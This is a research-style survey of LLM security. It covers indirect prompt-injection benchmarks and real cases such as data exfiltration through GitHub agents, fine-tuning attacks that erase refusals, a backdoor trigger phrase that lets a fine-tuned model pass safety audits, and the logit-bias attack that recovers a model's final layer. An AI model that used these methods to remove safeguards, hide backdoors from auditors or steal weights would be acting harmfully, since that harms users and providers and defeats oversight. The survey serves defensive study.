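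*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement with human attackers. The security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

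Those rates include the contestants' failed drafts. A real attacker who can practice on the same product would send only the version that worked, so her email could succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents that work through a command line. It gave 19 models 40 long jobs, such as fixing or deploying software, and planted instructions in files, file names and program output. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, but the models were as different as GPT-5.4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their individual rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. On cases chosen because attacks often worked, adding warnings to the agent's instructions cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Their effect on ordinary work varied by model.

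### What the tests assume

A planted instruction does harm only if three things happen:

P(harm) = P(agent reads it) × P(agent follows it, once read) × P(nobody stops it)

Suppose one agent in ten reads an attacker's text, a fifth of those follow it, and users stop half of the resulting actions. The attacker then succeeds 1% of the time, but a benchmark that measures only whether agents follow text they have read would give a success rate of 20%. Most benchmarks measure roughly this. AgentDojo, for example, uses a worked solution to each user task to make sure the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will look.

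The competition gave attackers a different advantage. Contestants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say that real attackers know less, and they call their results an upper bound for attacks that work within a single turn. A real attacker can sometimes guess the task, though. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The attacker posted a bug report in a public project, so she knew what the agent would be working on when the user asked it to deal with the report. The agent then copied information from the user's private projects into the public one.

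Current commercial coding agents, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, also differ from the benchmarks in their tools. They run commands and rewrite files, which AgentDojo's agents cannot do. Nguyen and colleagues criticize AgentDojo's ready-made tools as artificial and give their own agents only a command line. But they acknowledge that Claude Code and Codex have structured tools as well as a command line, so neither benchmark quite matches the products.

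Claude Code and Codex can also ask the user before running a command, although users can turn this off. AgentDojo, the competition and *INFUSE* don't include a user who can approve or reject actions. Such a user would probably prevent some attacks, such as a payment she never requested, but would help less when the attacker changes the account number in a payment she did request. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Claude's computer-control feature in which the harmful command was encoded, so a user asked to approve it would have seen a meaningless string. In EchoLeak, there was nothing for the employee to approve. Dziemian and colleagues add that agents' activity logs are too long for most people to check.

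Some commercial tests now restrict the attacker more carefully. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, describes a test by Gray Swan using 85 recorded agent sessions. The attacker could plant text only where a stranger could reasonably write and where text of any length would fit, which ruled out calendar titles and short product reviews. The attack also had to succeed within one turn.

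### Whether researchers were ahead of the products

Greshake and colleagues built a mock assistant that could read email before Microsoft sold one, and the flaws found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2024 and 2025 were of the kind they had warned about. They also anticipated a real attack in their experiment with saved notes. Chang and colleagues describe a document that made Copilot store an attacker's instruction in its memory, where it affected later conversations.

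Measurement and defense came later. AgentDojo appeared 15 months after OpenAI announced plugins, and CaMeL followed the next year. Hossain and colleagues argue that security research has not kept pace with agents. Only 4.7% of the papers they reviewed, all from 2023 to 2025, dealt mainly with agents' actions, such as misusing a tool or running harmful code. This figure probably overstates the gap, because they sorted papers by main vulnerability, and a paper about an injected email that triggers a bank transfer could count as a study of inputs. But only 3.5% concerned agents that execute code, which companies were already selling widely by 2025.

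Part of the delay is due to limited access. An academic can simulate an inbox in a few weeks but may have no way into a large company's office assistant, and it was a security company that found EchoLeak. Planting attacks on the public web could also harm strangers, so Greshake and colleagues kept their pages offline.

The 2026 competition narrowed this gap by bringing in OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, along with British and American government institutes. The institutes received all the attack data, and each company received the attacks on its own models and on open models. Outside researchers can ask Gray Swan to test a model against the full benchmark, but they can download only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Alibaba's Qwen and failed on every closed model.

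## Fine-tuning by customers: a service opened in 2023 and closing in 2027

Customers of a fine-tuning API can change the model itself, whereas a stranger who plants text in an email changes only what the model reads. In August 2023, OpenAI, which already let customers fine-tune older GPT-3 models, extended the service to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model it had trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers could start a training job on their own, without negotiating a contract.

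OpenAI expected ordinary business uses. Its announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, gives the example of a chatbot that always answers in German. Training on a 100,000-token file, with three passes through the data, would cost $2.40.

### What the company can see and control

An attacker who uses a fine-tuning API only uploads a file of training data. The company reads the file, trains the model, keeps the weights and answers queries to the new model on its own machines. In 2023, OpenAI let customers change only one training setting, the number of passes through the data. An attacker who has downloaded Llama, by contrast, can train it without Meta's knowledge on her own computer, with any data and settings.

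OpenAI could therefore reject her file, add its own examples, test the finished model before letting her use it, filter the model's answers, or shut the model down months later. The safety measure it announced at launch was screening all training data with its Moderation API, which checks text for harmful content, and with a second system built on GPT-4.

In return for giving up this control, the attacker gets to alter a model that she can't download, and she needs no hardware.

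### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., October 2023) reports tests of both kinds of access. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API and the smallest Llama 2 chatbot on their own computers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, had GPT-4 rate the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and counted the share that received a 5.

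| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience, none harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

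The starting rates differ because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions for each data set. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening stopped none of the attacks. On Llama 2, the same attack took only five updates to the weights.

Keeping the weights secret did not visibly protect GPT-3.5 Turbo in this study. The attacker who could only upload a file did at least as much damage as the one who had the other model's weights, although the two models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Stanford HAI, whose researchers had worked on the study, concluded in a policy brief that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

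The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter to people who aren't attackers. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and assumes the model will still refuse harmful requests. They suggest that training on new material may make a model forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

How much benign fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals depends heavily on the training data and on chance. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports three runs that trained a Llama 3.1 model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, each with a different random seed. The resulting models complied with 34.4%, 47.2% and 59.0% of harmful requests. When the training data was school mathematics problems, the rate was 0.3% in all three runs.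 A customer with a narrow task may therefore weaken refusals only slightly, while one who trains on general instructions can get a much less safe model by changing only the seed.

### Screening the training data

The obvious response to the harmful examples was better screening. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public Moderation API, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100. But neither system flagged any of the ten examples that encouraged obedience.

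Attackers then began to disguise harmful data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past data screening, the addition of safety examples, tests of the finished model and filters on its answers. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that caught this kind of attack by looking for suspicious exchanges as well as forbidden ones. They also showed that checking training examples or answers one at a time has a basic limit, because individually harmless examples can together teach a model something harmful.

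OpenAI did improve its checks. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests from April 2026, OpenAI consistently blocked an older attack on the GPT-4.1 models. The researchers suspect that it had learned to recognize the pattern. Their own attack still worked, using ten harmless examples, the fewest OpenAI accepted. For about $1.70, it made GPT-4.1 comply with 70.2% of harmful requests, and for about 10 cents it made GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest version, comply with 81.7%.

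Stricter screening also hurts honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer insists that a rejected file was clean and asks what triggered the block. Another says they spent time and money on a data set that was blocked a month later. Outsiders can't check these files, but the complaints show why a company can't reject everything that looks slightly unusual.

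### Hardening the model and controlling the training

A company can also prepare its model before any customer uploads data. Two well-known methods are Vaccine and Booster. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activations during safety training, in the direction that most weakens its refusals, so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. Booster, like TAR, rehearses an attack. At each step, the program tries out one small update toward harmful answers and measures how much it helped:

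total loss = safety loss + λ × (harmful loss before the trial update − harmful loss after it)

The harmful loss measures how badly the model predicts harmful answers. If the trial update lowers it from 4.0 to 1.0, the penalty is 3 times the constant λ. If the loss falls only to 3.5, the penalty is 0.5 times λ. The training therefore favors weights from which an attacker makes slow progress.

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) tested Vaccine, Booster and a combination of them on the smallest Llama 2 model. After an attack, the model treated with Booster alone had the highest refusal rate, 50%, but it still complied with five of the ten prompts. The result comes from a single run, and the researchers warn that the differences they found may not be statistically meaningful.

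The company can also intervene during training, because it runs the training program. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 examples of refusals into their 100 harmful examples, the share of fully harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca reduced the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. The model never became as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

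A newer method, SafeHold, tries to protect the whole refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models often began to refuse and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Of 32 requests for which one damaged model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, 22 still led to harmful content. SafeHold keeps the probabilities for the first token close to those of the original model, and also trains the model on complete refusals to eight fixed requests. It lowered the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The researchers acted as the provider themselves, using open models that write code.

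### Testing the finished model

A company can test what a customer's file did to the model rather than relying on how the file looks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses an AI agent that inspects the training data, queries the model before and after fine-tuning, and designs tests for the kind of attack it suspects. The agent caught about 50% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless fine-tuning jobs.

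Whether that is good enough depends on how rare attackers are. If ten of the 10,000 customers who submit jobs are attackers, the agent catches about five of them and wrongly flags about 100 honest customers. A person would then have to review about 105 cases to find the five attackers. The company would also have to pay to audit every job, and the paper names cost as an obstacle.

An attacker can also train a model to behave well when tested. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave fully harmful answers to only 4.2% of their test requests, but to 63.3% when they added a secret phrase to the same requests. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase could easily approve this model.

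Companies adopted such tests despite these problems. Microsoft evaluates a fine-tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also tested finished models, and its tests sometimes went wrong. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed even though an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. The reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

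### OpenAI closes the service

OpenAI is withdrawing the service in three steps. According to OpenAI's deprecation page, organizations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026. On July 2, organizations that had not queried a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to train new ones. On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose it too.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the models they were built on. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page (August 2026 version) lists October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. After that, researchers will be unable to repeat the attacks of Qi and colleagues or Yoon and colleagues on the original models, except perhaps through the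 dedicated capacity that OpenAI sells to some customers.

OpenAI gave commercial reasons for closing the service. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email to developers in which the company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions better, that prompting is cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning." The quoted passage doesn't mention misuse. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a developer who had received the email guessed that the company wanted to save money. The cost of screening and testing may have contributed to the decision, but there is no direct evidence that attacks led OpenAI to close the service. In response to the attack by Labunets and colleagues, Google restricted particular training settings but kept its service open.

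Customers can't easily check OpenAI's claim that newer models make fine-tuning unnecessary, because OpenAI does not appear to have offered GPT-5 or any later model on the self-serve platform. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, which covers a method that rewards good answers instead of supplying them, lists only o4-mini. All of these models date from April 2025. Selected customers may have been able to fine-tune newer ones privately. Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no models during the wind-down.

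OpenAI's fine-tuning service no longer covered the company's best models well before it closed to new customers. As recently as 2025, OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses, comparing it to having a suit tailored.

### What other companies still offer

Customers can still fine-tune closed models elsewhere. In May 2026, Sawers wrote that Google offered fine-tuning for Gemini through its Vertex AI platform and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. Microsoft's documentation that month still explained how to fine-tune OpenAI models on its Foundry platform. Microsoft screens the training data automatically, and a job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set level of severity.

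OpenAI has also worked directly with large companies. In April 2024, it announced that it was expanding its custom models program (*Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, 2024). In a notice added to this post in May 2026, OpenAI said it was winding down the fine-tuning platform but didn't mention the custom models program.

Anyone can fine-tune an open model, on rented computers or through a specialist firm that runs the training for them. Such a firm can screen its customers' data, but an attacker whose file it rejects can download the same model and train it herself. So the screening mainly protects the firm's reputation and honest customers who don't know what is in their data.

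### Whether the defensive research was wasted

Academics arguably spent three years developing defenses for a service that its owner then discontinued. How much of their work remains useful depends on who controls the training.

| Defense | Another company's fine-tuning service | Weights that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | Applies | Useless, because nobody sees the attacker's data |
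| Hardening the model beforehand | Applies | Applies in part, but the attacker can train for longer and choose her method |
| Controlling the training | Applies | Helps only users who choose to adopt it |
| Testing the finished model | Applies | Helps only those who check a model before using it |

The defenses therefore carry over to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in principle, but the reported numbers may not. Contracts with large companies change the threat more. A company under contract is unlikely to be an anonymous criminal, but its data may still contain unnoticed harmful examples or weaken refusals as Alpaca did. Privacy terms may also prevent the provider from reading the data. Akram and colleagues give this as a reason to harden the model beforehand, which requires no access to the customer's files.

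Much of the defensive work never depended on OpenAI's service. Outside researchers can attack GPT-4.1 through the API, but they can't install a new training method at OpenAI. To test one, they had to use models like Llama and take the provider's role themselves. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, Vaccine is the only defense against a fine-tuning customer. Its developers had not tested it on a production service or against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defense.

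The experiments used Llama models, whose weights will still be available after OpenAI's fine-tuning service closes in January 2027, so they will remain easy to repeat. But the methods were tested on the service less than the papers' introductions suggest, and the closure ends the chance to learn whether methods such as Vaccine would have worked on OpenAI's models.

Attack research loses more from the closure. Yoon and colleagues found a similar effect on open Llama and Qwen models, so their main conclusion will still hold. But Nasr and colleagues used the service to recover training data from GPT-4, and no open model can replace GPT-4 in that experiment, because the aim was to find out what OpenAI had trained on. The limit that Davies and colleagues demonstrated on OpenAI's service applies to any provider that judges examples or answers one at a time.

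A better criticism is that the attacker became less realistic while researchers were still studying her. In 2023, a fine-tuning API offered access to a model that nobody could download. By late 2026, open models had nearly caught up, and an attacker could download one far more capable than GPT-4.1 and avoid all of OpenAI's screening and tests. The main counterargument is convenience, since a fine-tuning job costs a dollar or two, while the largest open models need expensive hardware to train and run.

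This criticism doesn't apply to research on accidental damage. Honest customers still fine-tune models at Google, Amazon and on their own computers, and have no reason to evade a defense. SafeHold or a simple mixture of safety examples could help them even if a determined attacker would get around it.

It is hard to judge how many studies consider the fine-tuning customer as an attacker. Zhou and colleagues found this attacker in only three of the 120 studies they coded, but they included only representative studies of attacks on a model's behavior and left out work that requires changing open weights directly. Their count is therefore weak evidence that few people worked on this attacker. A single paper, by Tian and colleagues, compares SafeHold with five other defenses and discusses many more.

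### Papers written after the closure began

Several papers from the autumn of 2026 still give fine-tuning services as their motivation. Akram and colleagues open their paper with these services. *SLDR* (October 2026) assumes an attacker who can only submit training data through an API. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) simulates a provider that makes a model safe and then fine-tunes it on a customer's data. It compares its method with Vaccine and Booster. Tian and colleagues (November 2026) write that providers offer services for customizing models.

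That statement is still true of Google and Amazon, and the researchers may have begun their work before OpenAI's announcement in May. But the service on which Qi and colleagues first demonstrated the attack no longer accepts new customers. A paper that now cites their result as evidence of a current danger should name the remaining service concerned and state whether anyone has tried the attack there.

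Some researchers have adapted the provider's defenses to open models. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a developer that releases most of a model's weights but protects a small part needed for safety, for example by encrypting it. The developer keeps some of the control that a provider has, but the model is less open.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) distinguishes the threats more carefully. Its attacker fine-tunes a model that anyone can download. For one defense, which stops the training from changing certain weights, the paper assumes instead that a provider runs the training. It presents its results on mixed data as protection against accidental contamination, not against an attacker who decides how much harmful data to include. The closure of OpenAI's fine-tuning service therefore affects only the part of the paper that needs a provider, and that part would still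 apply at Google or Amazon.

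## Log-probabilities and logit bias: an attack that two API settings made possible

In 2024, OpenAI and Google took about three months to counter an attack that recovered part of a commercial model's weights. They could act this quickly because the attack depended on two optional API settings. By comparison, OpenAI is taking eight months to close its fine-tuning service.

One setting returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other was logit bias, which Microsoft defines as a number from −100 to 100 that the API adds to a token's logit before the model picks the next token. A value of 100 practically forces the model to pick that token, and −100 bans it. A shop that sorts emails with a model might use logit bias to restrict the model's output to category names, and log-probabilities to find the emails that a person should check.

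In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the two settings together to recover the final layer of two OpenAI models and the width of three others. They write that nobody had previously stolen any precise information about a deployed transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT. Companies were guarding this information. OpenAI, for example, left even GPT-4's size out of its technical report, citing competition and safety.

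### From an idea in 2020 to an attack in 2023

The researchers recount the attack's history in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They found the method in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023, they realized it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They built a working version in November and told the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day wait, OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, and the researchers then published.

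They write that the attack worked "because (and only because!)" a few companies offered logit bias. Anthropic had never offered it, so its models were not vulnerable.

Until then, most researchers, including these ones, had considered it impractical to steal a model's exact weights. Attackers had cheaply copied the simple classifiers sold in 2016, but later work on exact copying assumed an attacker who could feed a network any decimal numbers and read its outputs at very high precision. Even that attacker could copy only small networks. A language model's API accepts only tokens and returns rounded numbers, so researchers working on exact copying had been studying an attacker with powers that no OpenAI customer had.

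The idea for the new attack came before anyone saw how to use it on a product, so the API did not inspire it. But the API determined whether the idea could be used as an attack, and against which companies.

### Why a model's scores reveal its width

In its last step, a language model turns a list of h internal numbers into one logit for every token in its vocabulary. If g(p) is the list of internal numbers for a prompt p, and W is a table with one row per token and h columns, then

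logits = W · g(p)

The number h is the model's hidden size, or width. Models in the LLaMA family have hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. Such a model computes tens of thousands of scores from a few thousand numbers, so the scores cannot vary independently.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden size of 2. An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores in the last three columns.

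| Token | Row of W (hidden) | Prompt 1, g = (2, 1) | Prompt 2, g = (1, 3) | Prompt 3, g = (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| ran | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| sat | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 1 |

For example, the model computes the score for "ran" after the first prompt as 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. The attacker doesn't know this calculation, but she can see that every score in the third column equals the first column's score plus twice the second's. If the four scores could vary freely, a third column would almost never be a weighted sum of the first two. Here every further column will be such a sum, because the model computes all its scores from only two internal numbers. Since two columns are enough to build all the others, the attacker concludes that h is 2.

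This count is the rank of the table. Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank is at most h, since each column is a mixture of the h columns of W. It equals h if the prompts are varied enough and no column of W is redundant. An attacker who doesn't know h keeps sending random prompts until new columns stop increasing the rank. For a model with a hidden size of 2,048, this happens after slightly more than 2,048 prompts.

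Real scores contain rounding errors, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The researchers instead computed the table's singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and looked for where these values suddenly drop to almost zero. They checked the method on six open models whose hidden sizes are public. For five of them, including two Pythia models, the method gave the correct size or was off by one. For the smallest GPT-2, it gave 757 instead of 768, and the researchers found that this model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

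The same scores also reveal most of what there is to know about W. In the example, the first two columns of scores are W multiplied by a small table G, which contains the internal numbers for the two prompts:

G = [2 1; 1 3]

The attacker has the product W · G but not G, so she knows W except for an unknown mixing of its columns. More queries cannot remove that uncertainty, because mixing the columns differently and adjusting the model's internal numbers to match would leave its answer to every prompt unchanged.

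The method works only on the final layer. Earlier layers contain steps that aren't simple multiplication and addition, and the researchers saw no obvious way to handle those steps.

### How logit bias exposed the missing scores

No commercial API known to the researchers returned the scores of every token. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only a handful of the most likely tokens, too few for the calculation above, but logit bias let an attacker choose which tokens were included.

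Suppose "Paris" is the most likely next word, with a logit of 12, and "zebra" has a logit of −3, too low to appear. The attacker adds a bias of 20 to "zebra", which raises it to 17, and the API now reports log-probabilities for both words. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the gap between the two words stays the same. The attacker sees that "zebra" is 5 ahead, subtracts the 20 she added, and learns that its true score is 15 below that of "Paris". In general, for a token i, a reference token R and a bias B,

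logit(i) − logit(R) = log P(i) − log P(R) − B

where the probabilities are those the API reports after the bias. With a list of five tokens, one place goes to the reference and four to hidden tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 would therefore take about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only the hidden size can stop sooner, because she needs the scores of slightly more than h tokens.

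Carlini and colleagues studied several versions of the attack and linked each to a kind of API.

| What the API offers | Why the researchers studied it | Queries per score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores for every token | To explain the method and build the other attacks on it | One query returns every score |
| Top log-probabilities and logit bias | APIs of the time, such as OpenAI's | 0.25 |
| Logit bias without log-probabilities | APIs that companies might restrict in the future | 3.7 |

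Few papers link their assumptions to products so openly. The researchers call the first version of their assumptions a strawman, and the last version describes an attacker whose access had not yet been restricted. An attacker without log-probabilities can still raise a token's bias until the model chooses it, then use the bias needed to calculate how far the token's logit was below the top token's. The most efficient form of this attack takes about 15 times as many queries as the version for OpenAI's API.

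The researchers also tried an API that they considered more restrictive than any company would build. It reported the log-probability of the top token only, and customers could either lower a token's score by exactly 1 or leave it alone. Lowering a hidden token's score makes the top token very slightly more likely, and an attacker can calculate the hidden token's probability from the size of that change. This method took one query per score but gave much less precise results.

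### What the attack recovered and what it cost

OpenAI gave the researchers permission in advance to attack five of its models. One of the paper's authors worked there.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
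| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes. The researchers extracted the final layers of only ada and babbage, two small, old models that OpenAI was retiring. OpenAI found the extracted layers nearly identical to the originals, apart from the unknown mixing. For the other three models, the researchers estimated the cost of extraction from the model's size. The paper's headline figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to the instruct version, and the chat version would have cost four times as much. The researchers left out the sizes of both GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request, and deleted the stolen data.

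The prices are low partly because the queries are short. Finding ada's hidden size took up to two million queries, each only a few tokens long, and cost one dollar.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that learning the final layer seems to have no immediate practical consequences, and the model's width is of little immediate use either. The layer might help with some later attack, and the width could give a competitor a rough idea of the model's total size. The paper also leaves open whether this kind of theft is a greater threat than distillation, in which an attacker trains her own model on the target's answers. Its main claim is that exact theft from a commercial language model is possible, which is hard to dispute given OpenAI's confirmation.

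### The same leak as a tool for outside auditors

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak, but they argued that customers could use it to hold companies to account and that companies might want to leave it open.

The researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024, shortly before OpenAI changed its API. Repeating a query gave slightly different scores, perhaps because several copies of the model were running on different hardware, so they used two unbiased tokens in each answer to identify which copy had produced it. They found that the singular values computed from nearly 6,000 complete sets of scores dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

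Developers usually choose a power of two for the hidden size, or a sum of such powers, so Finlayson and colleagues guessed that it was 4,096 and that about 500 of their answers were corrupted. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo was rumored to have. They noted that width is not a reliable guide to parameter count for models that use only some of their weights for each token. Carlini and colleagues knew the confirmed hidden size but had agreed not to publish it, so outsiders still can't tell whether the guess was right. OpenAI had persuaded one group to keep the number secret while another was publishing an estimate, which suggests that such agreements protect little when anyone with an API account can run the measurement.

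For auditing, the set of scores that a model can produce matters more than the exact width. Finlayson and colleagues call this set the model's image and use it as a signature. In the example with four tokens, every column of scores is a mixture of the same two columns. A model with a different W would mix different columns, so its scores would almost never fit the first model's image. The researchers compared scores from one saved version of a small Pythia model with versions saved earlier and later in the same training, and with two related models. The scores fit only the version that had produced them.

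Repeated checks would show an outsider when a company had changed its model, and roughly how:

| What the auditor observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The same scores and the same signature | No update |
| Different scores but the same signature | A new hidden prompt, or further training that left the final layer alone |
| A different signature | Retraining of the whole model |

Security researchers could use the signature to tell whether a chatbot had changed between two runs of an attack. It could also expose a company that sells somebody else's model as its own. A mismatch wouldn't rule out theft, though, because the company could give the stolen model a new signature by training it a little further. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated the signatures on Pythia models, but on OpenAI's API they measured only the width.

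The most dangerous consequence they could identify was that the leak would let an attacker collect a model's full scores about 25 times more cheaply, which would help anyone training a copy. They still concluded that companies did not need to change their APIs.

Two groups found the leak within months of each other, which suggests that the API settings mattered more than one team's interests. Finlayson and colleagues mention another project from late 2023 that used logit bias to recover full sets of scores and reconstruct hidden prompts. All of these groups needed only the settings that OpenAI had documented for its customers, not the weights or any special access.

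### How OpenAI and Google responded

Carlini and colleagues listed several possible fixes. A company could remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden words, which would still serve some customers. It could add noise to the scores, at the risk of making them less useful. It could also disguise the model's width by adding meaningless columns to its final layer, which the researchers did to make the smallest GPT-2 appear to be 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768. A limit on the number of logit-bias queries per prompt would be harder to enforce, because an attacker could spread queries over many accounts.

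OpenAI and Google chose the simplest change and stopped customers from using both settings to full effect in the same query. According to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI's API still returned log-probabilities for the top tokens but calculated them as if the customer had set no bias. A boosted "zebra" could still change the model's answer but no longer appeared in the list of scores. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from getting log-probabilities for the words of their own prompts. Those log-probabilities would have made this attack cheaper.

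The new rule made the attack more expensive but didn't prevent it, since an attacker could still find each score by adjusting the bias. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that recovering the signature of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $410 with log-probabilities and $16,384 without them. They doubted that cost alone was enough protection, because an attacker who has recovered the signature once can collect later sets of scores with far fewer queries. Still, the response seems proportionate, because few people would pay $16,000 for a model's width and one scrambled layer.

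The fix was also quick compared with the defenses against jailbreaks or retraining, which academics were still revising years later. The companies controlled the setting that the attacker needed, so they didn't have to make their models more robust. Most of the paper's other defenses, such as disguising the model's width, became unnecessary before anyone had a reason to develop them further.

### Log-probabilities disappear from reasoning models

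After the change in March 2024, customers could still get log-probabilities as long as they didn't combine them with a logit bias. OpenAI restricted log-probabilities themselves on later models. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer traces this restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. Microsoft lists both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported on OpenAI's reasoning models.

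OpenAI later let customers turn off reasoning on some models, which made log-probabilities available again. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 provide log-probabilities only when reasoning is off, and the earlier GPT-5 models don't provide them at all. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives the same rule, but customers cannot turn off reasoning, and so cannot get log-probabilities, on GPT-6 Astra, which the guide presents as the company's most intelligent model.

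| OpenAI model | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Available |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Unavailable |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Unavailable, because reasoning is always on |

Even where the rules permit log-probabilities, customers have had trouble getting them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer tested four models with reasoning off. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned one and produced a server error when asked for more. Another developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but an error from GPT-5.4 mini. An attack that needs the top 20 alternatives could therefore work one week and fail the next.

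Google's policy has changed more often. In July 2025, more than a year after it had blocked the attack on its older PaLM 2 model, Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that customers could see up to 20 alternatives for each token, and promoted the feature as a way to build more reliable software. In his example, the model classifies a lukewarm restaurant review as "Neutral" with a log-probability of −0.02, or about 98%, while "Positive" gets −4.8, or less than 1%. A business could accept that answer automatically and send less certain ones to a person.

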